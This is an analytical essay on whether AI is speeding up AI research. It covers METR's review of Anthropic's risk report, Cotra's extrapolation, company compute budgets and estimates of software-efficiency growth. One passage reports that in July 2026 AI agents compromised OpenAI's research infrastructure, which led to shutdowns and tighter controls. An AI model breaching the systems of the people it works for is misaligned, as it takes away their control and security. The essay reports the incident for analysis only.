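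METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold by then. METR had been harsher about the February edition, writing in May that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion had it needed to rely only on the company's evidence.

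By the fall, Anthropic's own position had changed. Mowshowitz notes that in late September it put the speedup at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argues that Anthropic has already met it, because METR found that progress had about doubled and thinks AI is the main reason that progress is still so fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

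METR's figures closely but not exactly match Anthropic's two conditions. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's average, twice the average would be only 1.67 times the fastest rate. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, but METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

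The second condition is vague about how much of the speedup AI has to cause. If AI has to produce a full doubling by itself, an 80% share of a doubling falls short. If AI only has to be a plausible main cause, METR's judgment satisfies the condition, while Tadepalli's 44% makes it doubtful. But Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, not observe one, so a company whose progress is at 1.9 times the old rate and still accelerating should probably conclude that it has crossed the threshold. Crossing it would show that AI has become a large influence on the pace of research, but not that the acceleration can sustain itself.

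### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra then estimates the researcher uplift that a doubling of progress implies. If software progress has sped up but training compute growth has not, software must be improving more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the required speedup at about 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain. If labor and experiment compute are equally important to software research, and experiment compute has not grown any faster, researcher uplift must be the square of the software speedup, or about 4 to 9.

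She then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, and that growth in staff and compute used to be enough for one doubling a year. At two doublings a year, the research needed grows fourfold each year, but staff and compute supply only a twofold increase. AI has to supply another twofold increase every year to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra therefore thinks the uplift needed after several months of fast progress may be about 10, though she calls this very uncertain. She compares it to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside.

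An uplift of 10 is far above other recent estimates. Kwa's central estimate from Anthropic's code output in the second quarter was about 2.5. In April, Greenblatt guessed 1.55, and according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Cotra points out that the staff's own figure of 12 in polls is close to hers, but METR gave those polls little weight.

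Tadepalli's argument could explain the difference. If Anthropic increased its R&D compute in step with the productivity of its researchers, the speedup does not have to be squared to find the uplift, and an uplift of 2 to 3 would be enough to make software improve 2 to 3 times faster. METR's result could therefore reflect an uplift close to Kwa's estimate together with a large increase in compute for experiments, so it doesn't establish that researchers are ten times as productive.

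Cotra starts from an uplift of 10 and reasons that better AI will speed up researchers further, which will produce still better AI. If this acceleration compounds, she writes, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A constant doubled pace would deliver two years of ordinary progress by November 2027, and few people expected superintelligence from another two years at the old pace. The extrapolation therefore holds only if progress keeps getting faster, which depends on several conditions.

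Each better model has to increase research productivity enough to offset the growing difficulty of new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at about 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a rough test, take Greenblatt's 1.55 as the uplift in April, when Mythos Preview scored about 161, and Cotra's 10 as the uplift in October, from internal models about as strong as Fable 5.2, which scored 174. If labor and compute are equally important and compute is fixed, the pace of software research is proportional to the square root of uplift, so it would have risen from 1.24 to 3.16 times its unaided level, a gain of about 7% per point.

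That is less than half of what the loop would need to sustain itself, even with Cotra's high estimate of uplift. Both uplift figures are guesses, and the threshold is based on r, the returns to software research, being about 1. If r were 2, each point would require only about 7% more research, and the loop would be at the threshold. The case for compounding therefore depends heavily on r, which outsiders cannot estimate from METR's assessment.

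Compute for experiments also has to keep up, or researchers have to keep finding ways to manage without it. In Cotra's formula, each further doubling of the pace of software progress requires four times the uplift, so raising uplift from 10 to 40 would double the pace, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Her formula sets no ceiling on the pace, but a formula that treats labor and compute as poor substitutes would.

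AI also has to take over the work that people still do. An uplift of 40 is impossible if people must still spend even a twentieth of their old working time on tasks that AI can't speed up and nothing else can replace. METR's "signs of life" suggest that AI may soon take over some of this work. But in an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly gets close to full automation only by the end of that year, which is later than Cotra's naive date for superintelligence.

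Finally, progress on graded tasks has to carry over to everything else that superintelligence would require, and Anthropic has to train each new generation quickly enough to finish several within the year. Cotra's argument shows that a doubling of progress could be a sign of something much larger, which is a good reason to take short timelines more seriously. But her date depends on all of these conditions holding at once.

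### What outsiders can check

Readers who trust METR's judgment can treat its doubling as the conclusion of a team that saw far more than the public did. The redactions are a bigger problem for skeptics who prefer to judge the evidence directly, because they have little more than a few remarks from interviews and the index, which is compatible with a speedup anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. METR writes that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

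The missing evidence is also the most relevant to a software intelligence explosion. An outsider would most like to know how quickly Anthropic's software efficiency was improving, how much R&D compute that took, and what the researchers expected to run short of. METR's list of what it could not describe includes both estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. This is probably because competitors could use facts about what speeds up research, and Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

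Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on those grounds, according to Brinsa. He said that he shared many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR depends on companies for access and notes that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. It criticized them anyway, which is some evidence of its independence.

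Outsiders could check the conclusions without Anthropic's methods reaching its competitors. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let legislators see the full assessment. In September, Anthropic said it planned to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If a second team independently estimated AI's share from the same evidence, the comparison would show how much the 80% figure depends on METR's judgment.

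Much less evidence would settle Tadepalli's objection. Anthropic could publish an index of its R&D compute, set to 100 in October 2025, with final training runs listed separately from experiments. If compute for experiments grew no faster after that date than before, his explanation fails. If it grew several times faster, METR's 80% includes a large contribution from hardware.

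## How AI companies divide their compute

AI companies rarely publish how much of their R&D compute goes to experiments and how much to final training runs. Outsiders have estimated the split from leaked figures, stock-market filings and the released models. These estimates suggest that final training runs use a small part of R&D compute and that most of the rest goes to experiments. Skeptics can take this as evidence that compute limits research, but no one can tell from budgets alone how much more research extra labor would produce.

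### Five uses for the same chips

An AI company uses its compute in roughly five ways. Researchers run experiments, from small tests of an idea to large "derisking" runs that prepare for a final training run. They use existing models to generate training data for new ones. They do the final training run that produces the released model. The company runs the finished model for customers and for its own research agents.

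Company accounts don't separate these categories cleanly, partly because the same chips can do any of this work and partly because some work fits two categories. For example, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) asks whether a model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training data for it. Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which is inference, but the purpose is training.

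Safety work also uses compute that could go under several headings. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. A company could also reasonably record its research agents' inference as research, as inference or as a tool for staff.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

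The most detailed estimate for a leading company is Epoch AI's reconstruction of OpenAI's cloud spending in 2024. It puts the total at about $7 billion, of which $5 billion went to R&D and about $2 billion to inference. The final training runs of released models cost around $500 million, roughly a tenth of R&D spending. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, data generation, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, but the split among these is unknown.

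The totals come from reports in The Information and The New York Times about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" (spread in OpenAI's accounts) over multiple years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes the actual research spending $2 billion. It then added research to training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

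The two-year assumption has little effect on the conclusion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, R&D compute was $7 billion and final runs were about 7% of it. If the $1 billion was the whole cost, R&D compute was $4 billion and final runs were 12% of it.

Epoch had to model the cost of the final training runs, and GPT-4.5 accounted for most of that cost. It estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million. The low ends give $130 million and the high ends give $1.2 billion, which is about a quarter of R&D compute spending. For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of arithmetic operations used in training and converted it to a cost.

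The inference figure leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so serving OpenAI's models to customers took more compute in 2024 than OpenAI itself paid for.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) used the disclosures in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to check whether OpenAI was unusual. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025.

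Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by dividing the number of operations each model's training needed by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. They matched each company's spending to models released one quarter later, since companies pay to develop a model before releasing it. Final runs came to 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

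MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, which is too low because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its R&D total covers rented compute but not hardware the company owns.

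Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not fit. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error ranges, so they can't show whether the expectation is right.

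These are all shares of spending. Shares of computation could be quite different, because chips do more work per hour in a final run than in experiments. Engineers plan a final run to keep the chips busy, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Suppose final runs take 10% of spending and use 35% of the chips' theoretical speed, while everything else uses 15%. Final runs would then account for (0.1 × 0.35) / (0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.15), or about a fifth, of the computation.

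Spending is the better guide to whether researchers have enough hardware, because an experiment occupies a chip even when the chip is idle. If automated engineers reduced this idle time and raised the usage rate in this example from 15% to 30%, researchers could do twice as much experimental computation on the same chips. Such gains would help a software intelligence explosion get started, but they are limited because no chip can exceed 100% of its theoretical speed.

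### Growth since 2024

OpenAI's compute has grown much faster than its research needs alone would explain. Epoch AI cites a projection that the company's R&D compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Inference grew faster, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that R&D and inference took roughly equal shares in 2025.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D's share of the two | Final runs' share of R&D |
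|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion | About the same | About half | No estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | No estimate |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6%, for the year to September |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3%, for the year to June |

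R&D's share of OpenAI's compute therefore fell from about three quarters to a half in a year, a shift Lambert described as a sign of a slower future. But Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. Applying each year's split to those totals suggests that R&D capacity roughly tripled. The fall in share also came before agents did much of OpenAI's research, so it is weak evidence of how the company values research compute now.

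OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If half of that goes to R&D, it will spend about $25 billion on R&D compute, five times as much as in 2024.

Research agents are probably still a modest part of this, but that may soon change. In mid-August, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use was using more than $7,000 of inference a day at list prices. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. If 2,000 researchers averaged $4,000 a day over 250 working days, they would use $2 billion of inference a year. Four more doublings would bring that to $32 billion, more than the whole hypothetical R&D budget. List prices overstate OpenAI's own costs, but if spending keeps growing this fast, agents and experiments will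 soon compete for the same chips.

### Anthropic's stock-market filing

The figures for Anthropic in the table come from Epoch AI, which relied on press reports from late 2025. Anthropic reportedly spent the $4.1 billion on training its models. Epoch derived the $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, assuming that the other 60% of revenue all went to inference.

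Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, lists $7.33 billion in spending on compute and infrastructure for 2025, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. That is close to Epoch's total of $6.8 billion. R&D's share was 56% if the additional $0.5 billion all went to inference, and 63% if it all went to R&D.

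Anthropic's spending has grown quickly since. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third quarter alone cost $9.863 billion, according to the market-research firm Sacra, and spending over the first nine months was 4.3 times that of a year earlier. This fits Josh You's estimate that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year.

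Some of the growth in spending reflects higher prices rather than more computing power. Anthropic attributed most of the decline in its third-quarter margin to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, which is more than the increase in spending from the second quarter. It evidently wanted more chips badly enough to pay a premium for them. Tadepalli gave compute so much credit for the company's acceleration by assuming that its price stayed the same as Anthropic bought more. The premium makes that assumption less likely to be true.

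The expense line covers both research and service to customers, so it doesn't show which one needed the expensive chips. Comparing the expense with revenue narrows the possibilities a little. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch estimates that inference alone cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, so inference costs must have fallen substantially relative to revenue.

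The split depends heavily on how far the cost of inference per dollar of revenue fell. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion. If inference for customers cost 20 cents per dollar of revenue, it came to $2.3 billion, leaving almost 60% of compute spending for R&D. At 35 cents, only 28% was left. The filing's totals therefore don't show whether Anthropic puts most of its compute into research or into serving customers.

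In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's business plan as centered on recursive self-improvement. A breakdown of the company's spending would show how much compute it devotes to that plan.

Anthropic does not expect its hardware to stay fixed. Parekh and Mowshowitz both put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts and notes that Anthropic must pay about 70% of that amount whether or not it uses the capacity.

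The supply of chips will eventually limit growth on this scale. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If one company's purchases grow fourfold a year, its share of new chips rises by 60% a year, so a company that starts with 10% would need about two thirds of the world's output after four years. Once the leading companies have to slow to roughly the growth rate of chip production, it will be harder to attribute any further acceleration in their software progress to hardware.

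### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

OpenAI has published an account of one episode in which it abruptly changed what its researchers could do with their chips. On July 20, it found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Compute use for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

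On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities and required researchers to run them in more secure environments. Over the next week, the GPUs (AI chips) allocated to Astra models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls remains valuable and will naturally shift to other uses.

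These percentages imply that Astra models had about a quarter of the GPUs in these workloads before August 7 and about a tenth a week later, while the total number of GPUs fell by only around 2%. The figures cover the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed, not all its research. The period before August 7 was also unusual, because most of the Astra compute between July 20 and August 6 went to runs for testing the new safety and security measures.

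The quick reallocation is evidence that compute was scarce. If researchers had been short of ideas or of people to run experiments, more of the chips would probably have sat idle.

OpenAI's allocation figures don't show how valuable the other uses of its compute were. OpenAI had already arranged to pay for the chips, so its researchers had reason to run any experiment with some expected benefit. The replacement experiments might have been 95% as valuable as the Astra work, or 5%, and the figures would be the same. Telling these cases apart would require OpenAI to report what the replacement experiments found.

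OpenAI's account of the wider restrictions suggests that research can slow down even when chips stay busy. On August 18, it wrote that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Yet the total compute allocated to the workloads it analyzed had barely changed in the week after August 7. Engineering and safety requirements were holding back the most important work, while researchers used the chips for other work.

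For the same reason, a rule that restricts only a company's most advanced models may redirect the company's compute more than reduce it. A limit on total R&D compute would make such redirection harder.

### What a large experiment budget implies

Skeptics read these budgets as evidence that ideas are not the scarce input, since a company short of ideas would spend most of its money on people to think of them and relatively little on testing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on everything other than compute, including all its staff. MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times. Denain and Wu argue that companies at the frontier have to spend heavily to find out which of many plausible research directions work at scale. Millions of automated researchers would need to do that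 testing too.

A shortage of compute for experiments may have limited how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 because new post-training methods offered better returns, but OpenAI could not yet apply them at GPT-4.5's scale. According to Epoch, doing so would have required more data than OpenAI had, or more experiments than it had the compute or time to run. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation, and the limit may have been time or data rather than compute.

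Proponents can cite the same case. In Epoch's rough illustration, the new methods allowed a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training to match one with $200 million of pretraining and the same post-training. A large experiment budget had cut the cost of a final run roughly ninefold. If automated researchers could find improvements like that with fewer experiments, they could make much more progress with a fixed stock of chips.

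More generally, proponents reply that average spending doesn't show how much one more researcher or chip would add. A company might get most of its useful results from a few well-chosen experiments and use its remaining chips for speculative ones. It would spend an enormous amount on experiments, yet losing a tenth of its chips might hardly slow it down. Labor has also been expensive, so companies have had good reason to use compute generously when that saves researchers' time. Cheap automated researchers could plan each experiment more carefully and stop unpromising ones early.

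A company's budget gives some evidence of how much another researcher or chip would add to its output, if the company can buy both freely and divides its money well. Such a company should shift money between researchers and compute until the last dollar spent on each produces the same amount. Under the usual assumptions, if compute takes 60% of spending on the two, 10% more compute raises output by about 6%, and 10% more researchers raise it by about 4%. AI companies only partly meet these conditions, because chips are in short supply and good researchers are hard to hire.

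A company's budget split, like today's small speedups, is little evidence of what far more labor would do. In the CES formula, a weight of 0.6 on compute is compatible with a 60% budget share whether ρ is −1, which makes labor a poor substitute for compute, or 0. With 10% more labor, the pace of software progress rises by 3.8% if ρ is −1 and by 3.9% if ρ is 0. But a thousand times more labor would make progress only 1.7 times as fast in the first case and 16 times as fast in the second.

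The skeptics are right that experiments matter a great deal, and the spending figures are good evidence of this. But their conclusion holds only if abundant labor can't easily replace compute, and a single year's budget isn't enough to establish that.

### How the split should change as labor gets cheaper

A series of budgets could be much more informative than a single one, because the same research labor now takes less compute. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, not counting any improvement in the quality of the work.

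If labor easily replaces compute, companies should respond by spending a larger share of their research budget on labor. If it doesn't, the extra researchers will need more experiments, and the share that goes to experiments should rise. In the CES formula, when labor becomes ten times cheaper relative to compute, the ratio of experiment spending to labor spending changes by a factor of 10^(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Starting from a budget with 60% for experiments, that gives:

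| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | ρ | Experiments' share after labor becomes ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 83% |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 13% |

Davidson's preferred range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, therefore implies that experiments' share would stay the same or rise modestly. A rise to 80% or more would support the skeptics. These predictions apply to a company that can adjust both inputs, and they may not hold for a workforce millions of times larger than today's.

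To show how much compute goes to experiments, companies would have to report it separately from inference for their own research agents. Agent inference is a labor cost, even though it uses compute. If a company replaced half its researchers with agents and recorded their inference under "R&D compute," a skeptic could mistake the increase in compute for a growing need for experiments.

The most useful disclosure would be a quarterly record of chip-hours for each of the five uses, along with spending on research staff and the prices the company paid for compute. The record should list final training runs separately from experiments, since a company may enlarge those runs for reasons unrelated to cheap labor. It should include prices because a premium like the one Anthropic paid in the third quarter could raise experiments' share of spending even if researchers ran no more of them.

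Long contracts may slow changes in a company's total compute, but the company can still move chips between uses, as OpenAI did within a week in August. A year of quarterly figures could therefore show which way the split is moving, if agents became much cheaper over that year and researchers had time to change how they work.

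## Whether software efficiency is improving faster

Compute records show how much computing AI companies use for research, but the dispute also depends on what that research produces. In most published estimates, software efficiency rises several-fold a year, but the estimates are too rough to show whether that rate is increasing.

### Ways of measuring efficiency

One way to measure software efficiency is to choose a test score and track the least training compute any model needs to reach it. If that falls from 9 units one year to 3 the next, efficiency has tripled. But few models score close to any given value, so the estimate rests on only a few models. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in a 2026 newsletter on software progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound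 to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. The gap more likely reflects differences between the two companies than a month of progress.

Another method fits one formula to many models. In a simple version, performance depends on ln C + gt, where C is a model's training compute and t is its release date in years. A year's delay then improves performance as much as multiplying compute by e^g, so g = 1.1 means efficiency triples every year. This method uses more of the data, but the estimate depends on the formula chosen. Such fits can assume that every company has equally good software at any date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of one published estimate.

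Researchers can also track the cost of running a model of fixed ability. This is the most relevant measure for the feedback loop, because it determines how many automated researchers a company can run on its chips. But outsiders usually see only prices, which also depend on hardware and profit margins.

If efficiency grows by a factor F each year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln F months. A factor of 3 gives a doubling time of 7.6 months, and a factor of 10 gives 3.6 months.

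### The main estimates

The table's first two rows are older estimates. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied image recognition in 2022, and Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The newer estimates, from 2025, are by Aaron Scher, by a second group led by Ho, and by Whitfill and two coauthors. The image-recognition and running-cost figures are as reported in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and the rest are from Epoch AI's newsletter.

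| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 (history) | Training, image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 7.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 4.6 months |
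| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) | 2.8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Running cost, open-weight models | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) | 7.1 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 3.6 months |

Analyses of a software intelligence explosion have often relied on the threefold figure from 2024, which Epoch AI's newsletter argues is too low. That figure counts only pretraining, and none of the later estimates fully captures post-training, even though early reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some benchmarks. The newsletter therefore gives tenfold a year as a best guess, but calls the evidence shoddy.

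If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would improve a millionfold in six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and the author doubts that changes in algorithms alone could explain a millionfold gap between them. Better data and scale-dependent innovations, whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, probably both account for much of it.

Some of the gain from better data may come from not counting all the compute used. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, an apparent gain of more than thirtyfold. But that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would need compute to train both.

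Skeptics have another reason to doubt that such gains will continue. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that rejects claims of exponential improvement in training efficiency, points out that many gains come from optimizing for one particular setup. Engineers always have more of this work because the setup keeps changing, but the gains from optimizing any one setup are limited.

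The change from threefold to tenfold mostly reflects a revised measurement, so it isn't evidence of acceleration. Progress may also have sped up in recent years, as the newsletter acknowledges, but companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a trend.

### What falling prices show

Price data are more recent but cover a shorter period. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3, so the decline shows no obvious acceleration.

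Software is only one cause of the decline. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a decline of about ninefold. Shrinking profit margins may explain some of that, since a company can charge a premium for a new ability until its rivals catch up. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article also suggested that investors were subsidizing AI companies' prices.

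*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, separates these causes. It reports that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. For open-weight models, which many companies compete to host, a gain of about threefold a year remains after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Even that may overstate software progress, because developers can train a model for longer to make it cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times the training compute.

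Price declines can seem to be accelerating when they aren't. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a score falls 75-fold a year when the score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI had found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, with the fastest in the most recent year. Recent milestones were still in their early months, when costs fall fastest, so they could have produced that pattern even without any acceleration.

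Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while compute grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of compute therefore grew 1.77-fold, which is a doubling time of about 15 months. Li calculated this from chip sales and an index of chip performance. The index compares chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by their arithmetic speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). So the gain probably came from chips that suit inference better, not from better software, and a company with fixed hardware could not repeat it.

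### From efficiency to r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the number of times efficiency doubles in a year by the number of times research input doubles. Strictly, r refers to cumulative input, but if yearly input grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total eventually grows at the same rate.

Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 1.24 doublings a year. If efficiency triples each year, it doubles 1.58 times, so r is 1.58/1.24, or 1.28. If efficiency grows tenfold, it doubles 3.32 times and r is 2.68. Correcting the efficiency rate from threefold to tenfold roughly doubles r. Epoch AI's newsletter describes the increase as "several-fold," which is more than this formula gives.

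The choice of research input matters just as much. Tadepalli lists several possibilities, and the table shows what three of them imply.

| Research input | Growth per year | r if efficiency grows 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23-fold | 4.4 | 5.3 | 11 |
| Staff at leading companies | 2.4-fold | 1.07 | 1.28 | 2.68 |
| Staff and experiment compute together | 3.2-fold | 0.80 | 0.96 | 2.0 |

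In the last row, compute has two thirds of the weight, following Ho and Whitfill. With that weighting, even the value of 2.0 would fall to 0.67 if compute stopped growing. So a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency does not by itself imply that r is above 1 with fixed hardware.

The published estimates of r, which Tadepalli also collected, mostly rely on other kinds of software or on older data. The lowest comes from Erdil and colleagues' study of computer chess.

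| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Forethought, March 2025 | None | 1 to 4 | Several kinds of software |
| Forethought, August 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision, with adjustments |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
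| Tadepalli, 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mostly language models |

Forethought's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, includes adjustments for compute bottlenecks and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Forethought treats equal percentage changes in r as equally likely across this range, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1.

In Forethought's model, r also falls by a fixed amount each time efficiency doubles, until it reaches zero at the best software that the hardware allows. Forethought puts that limit 6 to 16 factors of ten away. If it is 10 factors of ten away, or about 33 doublings, an r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after five or six doublings, and the acceleration ends after roughly a 50-fold gain in efficiency. If r starts at 2.4, the acceleration lasts for about 19 doublings, a gain of more than 500,000-fold. A factor-of-two error in the starting r could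 therefore change the predicted gain by a factor of roughly 10,000.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The models behind these estimates treat research labor as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

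Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. "Capability" is the share of tasks that AI can do. "Efficiency" is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

More efficient AI software can't make up for missing capabilities, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output can't exceed 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what the human staff could produce alone. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about 6 times the human output, even if AI labor is free and unlimited. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

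Greater capability can't make up for a lack of efficiency either. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. Even if AI learns to do almost every task, the company has at most 2,000 researchers' worth of labor, because each new task AI takes on spreads the same compute more thinly.

The two conditions resemble the threshold for r. When cumulative research input doubles, both efficiency and the limit set by the human tasks must more than double. To check the first condition, Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth, with half the weight on the running-cost figure, and gets 2.5-fold growth a year. Compared with 2.4-fold growth in staff, that gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

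Nobody outside the companies has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to check the second condition:

capability returns = k × s × g_h / [(1 − σ) × g_R]

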